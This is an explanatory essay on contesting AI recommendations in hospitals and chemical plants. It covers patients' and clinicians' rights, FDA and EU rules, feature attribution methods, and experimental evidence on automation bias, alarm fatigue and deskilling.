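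A patient with a plausible claim of bias could have her own case investigated. One method is to change an input, such as her recorded sex, and look further if the output changes. This test can miss bias, because other inputs can carry much of the same information.

Ploug and Holm argue that patients should be able to contest human diagnoses as well as AI ones. This answers the objection that a right to contest AI diagnoses holds AI to a higher standard than doctors, who can't fully explain their reasoning either. The information would differ, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2021) defines the right as one application of a general right to contest medical decisions and requires it to be proportional to the costs it imposes on others. Its version of the right includes a list of fourteen pieces of information.

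Another objection is that explanation requirements would force hospitals to use simpler, less accurate models. That could happen if a person had to be able to work through every calculation, which is impossible for a large neural network. Ploug and Holm ask only for the key inputs and facts about how developers built and tested the system, so they expect no loss of performance with any type of AI.

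This is a little optimistic. A neural network doesn't list its key inputs, so someone has to estimate them, and the methods for doing so can mislead. The probabilities of alternative diagnoses are useful only if the model is calibrated, and an alert designed for a single condition has no alternatives to report. A hospital could also supply all thirteen items and still refuse to reconsider anything, because the information gives patients grounds for a challenge but doesn't guarantee them a reviewer or a remedy.

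Ploug and Holm wrote their list for health care, where decisions are supposed to serve the patient. They suggest that stronger requirements could be reasonable where interests conflict, as in lending or criminal justice. Interests also conflict in an industrial plant, because the company gains from higher output while operators bear part of the risk. Operators therefore have a good case for receiving at least as much information as patients, including what an optimising panel is set to maximise.

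### What FDA expects a clinician to see

In US law, the ability to question a recommendation matters most in criterion 4, one of the four conditions that keep decision-support software outside device regulation. The software has to be intended to let a health professional review the basis of its recommendations independently. FDA recommends that the developer provide the following, in the software or its labelling:

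- the purpose of the software, its intended users and its intended patients;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the data, the study results and any patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

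The FDA expects adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against overloading users and notes that some developers may need to test whether professionals can use the information.

One of FDA's examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. The software identifies the clinical guidelines it uses, describes how the patient's data match the criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected data were missing. A doctor who disagrees can point to a specific criterion that the patient doesn't meet. Trained models can qualify too, since FDA includes machine learning among the methods a developer might describe. But a summary of how a neural network was trained gives a doctor much less to challenge in an individual case.

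FDA excludes time-critical software from criterion 4 partly because of automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because no prompt appeared. The agency considers the bias stronger when people must act urgently and lack time to consider other information. Covington notes that FDA moved this limit from criterion 3 to criterion 4 in 2026 but still didn't explain when a decision counts as time-critical. A developer whose software predicts deterioration over the next two days therefore can't be sure whether the exclusion applies.

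FDA's argument is weaker for information that a nurse can learn months before she uses an alert, such as its purpose, training data and error rate. At the bedside she needs to review only the facts about the patient, and a good display could make that quick. Still, she may have time to check the patient but not to question a neural network's output, and FDA has reason to doubt that busy staff would question it.

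Criterion 4 is a condition for avoiding device regulation and doesn't give clinicians a right to this information. A developer who accepts device regulation doesn't have to meet the criterion. Users of a sepsis alert therefore can't count on receiving everything on FDA's list, although the labelling rules for devices may require some of it. The criterion also doesn't require anyone to inform the patient.

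### When the doctor and the AI disagree

A doctor who has good grounds for rejecting an AI diagnosis can't debate it with the system. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, contrast this with a disagreement between two doctors, who can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they agree to gather more evidence. An AI system can't respond to reasons or take responsibility for a mistake, so the doctor must justify rejecting a result that may come from a very accurate system. They compare this to asking a colleague for a second opinion, receiving a different diagnosis, and learning that the colleague died before explaining it. Even if the colleague had an excellent record, the doctor shouldn't simply adopt the diagnosis.

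Under a proposed "rule of disagreement", another physician must give a second opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge. If the system agrees, no further step is required. The rule could save a lot of work where a second human opinion is now routine, as in German breast cancer screening. If the AI and the first reader agreed on 920 of 1,000 scans, only 80 would need a second human reader. However, if both missed the same cancer, the scan would not get the second human reading that might have found it.

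The rule works poorly for an inaccurate alert. In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, the sepsis alert gave 158 false alarms and missed 47 cases. A doctor who was always right would disagree with it 205 times, and the hospital would have to arrange a second opinion each time without improving anyone's care. Requiring second opinions only for high-stakes conflicts would be more practical, for example when a doctor plans to withhold antibiotics from a patient with a very high score. Kempt and Nagel's introduction refers to AI opinions that "deviate too far" from the doctor's, but the rule covers any contradiction, so each hospital would have to decide which disagreements require a second opinion.

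The rule also assumes that the doctor makes a diagnosis before consulting the AI. Kempt and Nagel accept that this sacrifices some of the technology's speed and does not help places without doctors. They think the need for care in those places could justify tools that laypeople use alone. A sepsis alert comes before the doctor's assessment because its purpose is to prompt one, so it may already have influenced the diagnosis by the time the doctor examines the patient. A second doctor would give a more independent opinion if they examined the patient before seeing the score.

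In a control room, a shift supervisor or an on-call engineer could give the second opinion. The plant also has to decide in advance what the operator should do if neither answers in time. One option is to choose the action that does the least harm if it is wrong. In the methanol tank example, that means using the backup nitrogen supply, which is tolerable whichever fault is real.

### Building in ways to object

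Ploug and Holm's proposed right applies after a diagnosis. They distinguish it from "contestability by design", in which developers plan for objections while building the system. They draw several suggestions from work by Hirsch and colleagues on software for mental health care: introducing the system in phases and rewarding expert users for feedback, letting users trace a summary score back to its details, and recording users' disagreements.

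A company could start by using the control-room panel on one process unit and give operators paid time to report errors. An operator who sees "controller failure, 70%" could open the sensor readings that led to that diagnosis. If they rejected the advice, they could choose a reason with one tap and add details after the incident.

Users should also be able to correct the facts behind a recommendation. If a high heart rate came from a loose sensor, the nurse should be able to mark the reading as wrong and have the software recalculate the score. Kempt and Nagel warn against letting doctors adjust how an AI interprets the data, because they could keep changing the settings until the AI agreed with them, and it would no longer be a check on their judgement. A reasonable compromise is to let users correct inputs but not change the model's settings, and to keep the original recommendation on record.

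Some objections concern the system's design. Patients may want to dispute how a hospital weighs missed sepsis against unnecessary antibiotics, and a complaint about one person's treatment is unlikely to settle that. Hospitals can consult patient representatives before choosing the alert threshold, and plants can consult operators. After launch, the team responsible for the threshold could review rejected alerts and missed cases each month. It should also review some accepted alerts, because people challenge only the errors they notice.

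The PIC/S draft Annex 22 covers models that a medicine manufacturer has tested less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision. The manufacturer should define the operator's responsibility, monitor the operator's training and consistent performance, and keep records. Depending on the risk, someone may have to review or test every output. This makes the operator part of the quality control. If managers measure consistency by how often an operator agrees with the model, they will discourage the challenges that the operator is there to make.

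### Legal rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them. If a decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

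Ploug and Holm base their argument partly on Article 22, but the right they propose goes much further. The article normally won't cover a sepsis alert because a nurse and a doctor decide how to respond. A hospital can't avoid the article by adding a person who approves everything, since European data protection authorities require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

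A patient could try to apply the same reasoning to a sepsis score. The Saudi trial suggests that this would be difficult, at least for an alert like the one it tested, because doctors there gave new antibiotics to most patients who triggered an alert, even where the alert was hidden from staff. The patient's argument would be stronger in a hospital where doctors prescribed antibiotics after every alert without examining anyone. The law therefore gives patients less protection against AI advice that influences a doctor's decision without determining it.

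Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision they are subject to and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for critical infrastructure systems. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

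| System | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert on a ward | Normally no; staff decide | No; high-risk through Annex I, as a medical device |
| Software that interprets X-rays for a radiologist | Normally no; staff decide | No, for the same reason |
| Software that prioritises patients in an emergency department | Only if staff have no real say | Yes; Annex III lists emergency patient triage |
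| Fault-diagnosis panel in a chemical plant | No; the decision concerns equipment | No; not listed in Annex III |
| The same panel as a safety component in a gas network | No, for the same reason | No; listed, but covered by the exception |
| Software that evaluates operators' work | Only if managers have no real say | Yes; Annex III lists the monitoring of workers |

Article 86 therefore leaves out most clinical AI. Most devices on the FDA's public list of AI products are for radiology, and similar products in Europe would normally be high-risk only as medical devices. The main exception is emergency triage, which might cover a hospital's use of sepsis scores to decide which patients to see first, but probably not their use only to prompt a check.

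The right to an explanation doesn't cover advice on running industrial processes, because an ordinary chemical plant isn't in Annex III and the infrastructure that is listed falls under the exception. Abbas and colleagues propose a panel that estimates whether the operator is coping. If a company used those estimates to evaluate its staff, an operator could ask for an explanation of a decision that affected his job, but still not of the advice on the reactor.

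Even where Article 86 of the AI Act applies, it gives people a right to an explanation but doesn't require anyone to reconsider the decision. Other rights can fill part of the gap. Article 16 of the GDPR lets patients have inaccurate personal data corrected, whether or not a person made the final decision. Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to the authorities if they have grounds to believe someone has broken the Act, though an incorrect diagnosis isn't necessarily a breach. Patients can also ask for another doctor's opinion or sue for negligence, and these may be more useful than any right specific to AI.

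### Does a challenge need an explanation?

People disagree about whether someone challenging an AI recommendation needs to know how the AI reached it. Some argue that good test results are enough, just as doctors prescribe some medicines because trials show that they work, even if nobody fully understands how. Kempt and Nagel consider a similar argument for AI, that if certification shows a system is at least as accurate as most doctors, refusing to use it because it can't give reasons would lead to more wrong diagnoses. On this view, thorough testing and compensation for mistakes would protect patients better than requiring explanations.

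Kempt and Nagel reply that accuracy is a reason to trust the system in general but doesn't settle a disagreement about one patient. If a hospital always follows the more accurate party, it resolves the disagreement without finding out who was right. They also doubt that current explanation methods provide what doctors would call reasons. The methods show which inputs are associated with the output, and the doctor interprets these associations using their own medical assumptions. Kempt and Nagel think the result is useful as extra evidence but can't replace a colleague's opinion.

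Both arguments are partly right, because they apply to different challenges. A hospital deciding whether to buy a sepsis alert mainly needs to know how well it performs. A doctor deciding about one patient needs evidence about that patient, but much of it can come from outside the model. If the patient has a normal temperature and a clear alternative diagnosis, the doctor can challenge the alert without knowing anything about its neural network. Knowing which data the model used also helps, since a wrong or missing value is a strong reason to reject the result.

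An explanation matters more when the AI is very accurate and nobody can check its answer independently. Suppose a model that is right 95% of the time predicts that a patient will respond badly to a medicine, and no other test can confirm it. The doctor has little reason to overrule the prediction without knowing what distinguishes this patient from the others. A correct explanation might provide that reason, but experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors have had mixed results.

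### Feature attribution and Annex 22

Feature attribution methods estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. In clause 8 of the draft Annex 22, PIC/S asks medicine manufacturers to record, during testing, which features contributed to each classification or decision by a critical model. Where applicable, manufacturers should use methods such as SHAP or LIME, or heat maps that highlight parts of an image. Depending on the risk, someone should then review whether those features are relevant and appropriate before approving the test results.

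SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared payoff fairly among players. It adds the inputs to the calculation in every possible order and averages the change that each one makes. With two inputs A and B, the contribution of A is:

φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Here v is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in brackets. Suppose a sepsis model predicts a risk of 5% with no information about the patient, 15% given only that her lactate (a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis) is high, 10% given only that her heart rate is high, and 40% given both. Lactate contributes ½ × 10 + ½ × 30, or 20 percentage points, and heart rate contributes ½ × 5 + ½ × 25, or 15. Together they account for the whole increase from 5% to 40%.

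The calculation is less clear when inputs are closely related. Suppose a reactor has two thermometers that normally agree, and the panel's model uses only thermometer A. Both read high, and the predicted risk of a fault rises from 10% to 60%. To calculate thermometer B's contribution, the software needs a rule for what the model would predict given only B's reading.

| Assumption about the unknown reading from A | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
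|---|---|---|
| It is probably high too, because the thermometers normally agree | 25 points | 25 points |
| It could be any normal reading, regardless of B | 50 points | 0 points |

Under the assumption in the top row, B gets half the credit although the model ignores it, so an operator who knew that B was faulty might wrongly reject the warning. The assumption in the bottom row gives the correct answer about this model, but if the model used both thermometers, it would require predictions for combinations of readings that almost never occur. Users need to know which assumption was used, and the usual bar chart of contributions may not show this.

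LIME instead makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results near the case in question. The explanation depends on how far "near" extends. For example, if a panel gives a 5% risk of a fault below 85°C and 60% above it, then at 84°C, changes of up to half a degree make temperature look irrelevant, while changes of up to five degrees make it look decisive. The changes are also random, so two explanations of the same recommendation can differ unless the software repeats the same random choices.

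Even an accurate attribution describes the model, not the patient or the reactor. If lactate contributed 20 points to a sepsis score, that doesn't mean the patient has sepsis or that lowering her lactate would help. Similarly, a heat map may show that an inspection model reacted to the neck of a vial, but not whether it detected a crack or a reflection there.

The methods are more useful for finding out whether a model relies on the wrong information, which is the purpose of the review in clause 8. Attribution could have shown that the first version of Epic's sepsis model sometimes gave high scores because a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. But the review depends on the test data. The tool that graded manufacturing deviations relied on words such as "sterile", and a reviewer who looked only at results from the sterile site would probably have considered those words relevant. The problem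 would have appeared only in tests with reports from the packaging site.

Clause 8 also applies only during testing. It doesn't require a manufacturer to show operators why the model made a particular recommendation, so it helps the people who approve the model more than those who use it. A plant that wants operators to challenge recommendations has to provide that information separately.

For language models, the clause would be harder to satisfy. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the draft's demand for SHAP or LIME fits badly with models that generate their stated reasons after the fact. A language model can give a wrong batch temperature and justify it fluently, with reasons that have little to do with how it produced the number. The clause may still change, since the draft annex received about 1,300 public comments and was under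 revision in February (EMA, 2026). If the final text allows language models in critical work, PIC/S will have to decide what evidence could replace feature attribution. One candidate is a source such as the relevant line of the approved batch record, which would let the operator verify the temperature without relying on the model's explanation.

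## How well people catch wrong recommendations

The freedom to refuse a recommendation protects people only if someone notices that the recommendation is wrong. When researchers deliberately gave doctors wrong advice, the doctors often followed it. Many rules still rely on people to catch errors. FDA's exemption for decision-support software relies on doctors to review the basis of the advice, and a company that keeps its control-room panel purely advisory relies on operators to spot bad suggestions.

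### Errors of commission and omission

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of mistake caused by automation bias. People make commission errors when they follow incorrect advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission errors when they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them.

A doctor makes the first kind of error by ordering antibiotics after a sepsis alert when the patient is plainly dehydrated and shows no sign of infection. A nurse makes the second by waiting for an alert although the patient is feverish and confused. A control-room operator might adjust the nitrogen flow by hand because the panel lists the controller as the fault, even though a gauge shows that the nitrogen supply has failed. Another might ignore a rising temperature because the panel shows no alarm.

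The experiments with doctors described below mainly measure commission errors. Omission errors could matter more for a sepsis alert, because the first version of Epic's model gave no warning for about two in three septic patients.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies have found algorithm aversion, a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, so the same doctor might overrule it on a familiar condition and accept its advice on a rare one.

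### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue is a decline in people's response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examined how 112 primary-care clinicians responded to computer reminders. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during the same patient encounter.

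In the earlier example of 1,000 hospital patients, the alert went off for 181 patients, 23 of whom had sepsis. If tired nurses checked only half of the alerts, chosen at random, they would reach about 12 of the 70 septic patients instead of 23. The alert's measured sensitivity would still be 33%, but its effective sensitivity would be only about 16%. Nurses who can tell at the bedside which alerts are plausible would miss fewer septic patients.

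A high rejection rate doesn't prove that staff have alarm fatigue. In this example, a nurse who never made a mistake would reject 158 of the 181 alerts, or 87%. To tell good judgement from fatigue, the hospital would have to check how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

Making an alert more accurate reduces fatigue, but it may also make the remaining errors harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a target in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If people look for AI errors in a similar way, they will miss a larger share of them when the system makes fewer.

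### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some cases without AI, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the participants also saw heat maps showing which areas of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

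| Advice shown | Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a difference that could be due to chance, even though they highlighted areas with no bearing on the disease, which should have exposed the bias. Participants also lost far more from a biased prediction than they gained from a standard one. At these averages, they would have done better without AI if more than about one prediction in five had come from a biased model.

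An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, also from 2023, produced a larger effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

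| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings after a correct suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. The experiment had no readings without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the drop in accuracy came from misleading suggestions and how much from losing the help of correct ones. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories also takes some judgement, so the wrong suggestions were probably easier to accept than obviously absurd ones would have been.

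These figures don't mean that the radiologists would be better off without AI. Suppose advice is correct in a share *p* of cases. If people decide correctly with probability *a* after correct advice and *r* after wrong advice, their overall accuracy is:

p × a + (1 − p) × r

If their accuracy without advice is *h*, the advice helps only when:

p > (h − r) / (a − r)

Suppose inexperienced radiologists would rate 65% of mammograms correctly on their own. With the percentages in the table, the threshold above which an AI improves their accuracy is (65 − 19.8) / (79.7 − 19.8), or about 75%. An AI that was right 95% of the time would raise their accuracy to about 77%, even though they would catch few of its errors. The calculation is rough because people may adjust their trust as they learn how often the AI is wrong. But it shows that a hospital can benefit from an accurate system even if its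 staff's review is a weak check on the system's mistakes.

### Wrong advice from language models

Language models present wrong advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of whether doctors would notice errors in advice from ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

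Reviewers who didn't know which advice each doctor had received scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the partly flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the partly flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the advice given to the second group was sound. If that group did as well as the other on the three cases with sound advice, its first choice was correct in only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably had a larger effect on the doctors who read them. The trial was small and used fictitious cases, but it is strong evidence that doctors who have taken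 a training course can still be misled by wrong advice.

This trial also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure unaided performance. Wrong AI advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were on their own. According to the review, correct advice increased the probability of a correct decision tenfold, but this must refer to the odds unless participants were right less than 10% of the time without AI.

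The doctors who most need advice may be the least able to check it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from language models improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Much of this improvement disappeared when the models gave biased answers. Junior doctors therefore stand to gain the most from such a tool when it is right, but a hospital should expect them to catch fewer of its errors than specialists would.

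Doctors can also fail to use good advice from a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the gap may reflect how the doctors phrased their questions, but they evidently missed much of the possible improvement.

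Evidence from working clinics is more reassuring, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared clinical notes written by doctors with and without help from a chatbot called PreA. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But the notes would also look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious error in its output.

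The timing of a recommendation may also affect whether doctors catch its errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials use written cases in which all the facts are available from the start. In that study, doctors instead received suggestions while they were still questioning a simulated patient, and they too showed signs of overreliance. A suggestion at that stage could influence which questions the doctor asks, so the facts that would contradict it might never come up.

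### Operators in a simulated control room

In the formaldehyde-plant experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the groups with and without an AI suggestion box had the same process screens and written procedures. Each person handled three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. The researchers recorded reaction and recovery times, the plant's final state, control actions, eye movements and pulse, and measured workload and situational awareness with questionnaires.

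The group with the suggestion box was faster, followed the prescribed settings more closely, had fewer alarms and reported less workload, but had lower situational awareness. The two groups were about equally successful at recovering the plant, and the consequences of the faults were similar. In the scenario with an alarm flood, participants with the AI struggled to recover the plant and to follow the suggested values precisely. The paper's results section reports better overall performance without the AI, but its discussion reports the opposite.

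Abbas and colleagues didn't test wrong suggestions. They treated the AI's control values as optimal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error, so checking the advice could only slow participants down. One participant who compared suggestions with the written procedures recovered more slowly, and with worse consequences, than another who relied on the AI. Two people can't establish a pattern, but a plant manager could easily mistake such a result for evidence against checking. If some suggestions had been wrong, the slower participant might have prevented an accident by checking them.

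All the participants were students with little knowledge of chemical engineering. Experienced operators might notice a bad suggestion sooner, or might dismiss more good ones. Abbas and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Hsieh and colleagues on nuclear plants, in which 32 students made 25% fewer errors and decided 25% faster with a decision aid.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested how people respond to false advice in a process-control simulation. They recorded which readings 24 participants checked before acting on an automated aid's fault diagnoses. Participants generally checked too little to verify the advice, and those who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least. The study is old and small, but recording which readings operators check would still be useful in a plant, because it helps to distinguish operators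 who verified a correct suggestion from those who agreed with it and were lucky.

### Loss of skill

People who regularly use AI for a task may also become worse at doing it without AI, which would make them less able to catch the AI's errors. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without AI in the three months after.

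Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

The study wasn't randomised, however, and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. Colonoscopies done with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate without AI, which suggests that something besides skill had changed. If the AI improved detection as intended, a change in the patients or workload could have lowered both later figures. Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't establish it.

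The result also doesn't show how quickly nurses would lose the ability to recognise sepsis without an alert. But it is a reason for hospitals and plants to measure how well staff perform unaided before introducing AI, because they couldn't detect a later decline without that baseline.

### Recording a judgement first

One remedy is to make people record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. In the formula above, answering first raises *r* but lowers *a*, so the remedy helps most when the AI is often wrong or the person is good at the task.

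*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including having them decide first or wait for the AI's answer. In an online experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these methods reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so staff in a busy hospital might look for ways around them.

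A sepsis alert comes too early for the full method, but the hospital could tell the doctor only that an assessment is due and show the score once the doctor has done it. In the control room, an operator with 12 minutes' warning might have time to pick the most likely fault from a short list before the panel shows its diagnosis, but with one minute's warning, the delay could be more dangerous than the bias it is meant to prevent.

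### Contrastive explanations

Ordinary explanations support the AI's answer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A contrastive explanation instead compares the case for one answer with the case for another. If pressure falls in the methanol tank, the panel could show the evidence for a failed controller beside the evidence for a failed nitrogen supply and let the operator choose.

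Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe an experiment in which medical students and clinicians each diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and then five with two competing diagnoses. In one version, a single system presents both diagnoses; in the other, two systems each present the case for one. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the design, so it provides no evidence yet that showing competing diagnoses helps. Because everyone sees the single recommendations first, practice or tiredness could also affect the comparison.

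If both options are wrong, two well-argued diagnoses may make a third seem less likely, so the screen should also offer "neither". Presenting a strong and a weak diagnosis as equals could also lead people to reject correct advice.

### Showing uncertainty

The evidence is better for telling people which recommendations need checking. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families.

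Doctors who received these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the size of the 14-point drop that planted errors caused in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and aren't directly comparable. The design also doesn't separate the benefit of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light.

The method depends on the other models recognising the error. They may detect an error that researchers insert on purpose more easily than one that language models tend to make themselves. If all three made the same mistake, the light would be green, and the doctor might trust the wrong advice even more. A hospital should therefore test the light on errors the system has made and report how often it was green.

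### Training with planted errors

Explaining automation bias to people seems to be less effective than letting them experience it. In the study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw the diagnostic aid fail during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen it fail checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but still not always enough.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on the limits of AI and did a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

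Airport security software already inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, so staff practise with planted errors during normal work. Hospitals can't safely do the same with live sepsis alerts, since a false alert takes a nurse away from other patients and might lead to unnecessary treatment, but they can use stored cases instead. Industrial plants can use a simulator, where the panel might name the controller as the cause of a fault while the readings indicate a problem with the nitrogen supply.

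The exercises should also include plenty of correct advice. Otherwise, operators may learn that every exercise contains a mistake and start rejecting everything. The errors should resemble those the system actually makes, because practice in spotting absurd errors is unlikely to help operators catch plausible ones.

### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must enable the people responsible for oversight to:

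- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

A nurse can easily dismiss a sepsis alert, but noticing that the alert is wrong is much harder. Article 14 sets no minimum for how often people must catch such errors. Knowing that AI can be wrong is also a weak safeguard, since errors planted in AI recommendations misled even doctors with 20 hours of AI training.

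Providers should test intended users with wrong recommendations because, on the better reading of the article, people can't "effectively" oversee a system whose errors they rarely notice. The article doesn't explicitly require such a test, and a provider might argue that it complies by supplying a warning about automation bias, a training course and an override button. Technical standards or the authorities will have to settle how much evidence is enough.

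These duties usually won't cover an advice panel in an ordinary chemical plant. But its operators are just as likely to trust a wrong suggestion, so the plant's owner has the same practical reason to test them.

### Why Annex 22 monitors the operator

Unlike Article 14, the draft Annex 22 treats the human reviewer's performance as something to measure. Under clauses 3.3 and 10.5, a manufacturer that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision should keep records and monitor the operator "like any other manual process".

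Pharmaceutical Online describes this as testing the model less and monitoring a human reviewer instead. The author, a compliance consultant, considers the monitoring harder because most companies have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

The trade makes sense only if the reviewer catches enough errors. Suppose a model classifies 10,000 vials and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 20, while one who catches 25%, as some of the radiologists did in the mammography experiment, leaves 150. The manufacturer can't tell which figure is closer to the truth without measuring how many errors the reviewer catches.

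Manufacturers already test people who inspect vials by eye on sets that contain known defects. They could test people who review an AI model's recommendations in a similar way, by mixing cases with known answers into practice sessions. If a reviewer caught all 29 of 29 independent errors, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the reviewer catches more than 90% of errors, by the same calculation used earlier for safety functions. The manufacturer would also have to count how many correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch every error. Repeating the test at the end of a long shift would show whether the reviewer does as well when tired.

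The draft has a gap because neither clause applies if the manufacturer has fully tested the model, even though automation bias remains. In clause 4.3, PIC/S asks that a model perform at least as well as the process it replaces. A manufacturer that has measured its staff's performance for this comparison could also measure how well they perform with the model's advice, which may differ from how well the staff or the model performs alone.

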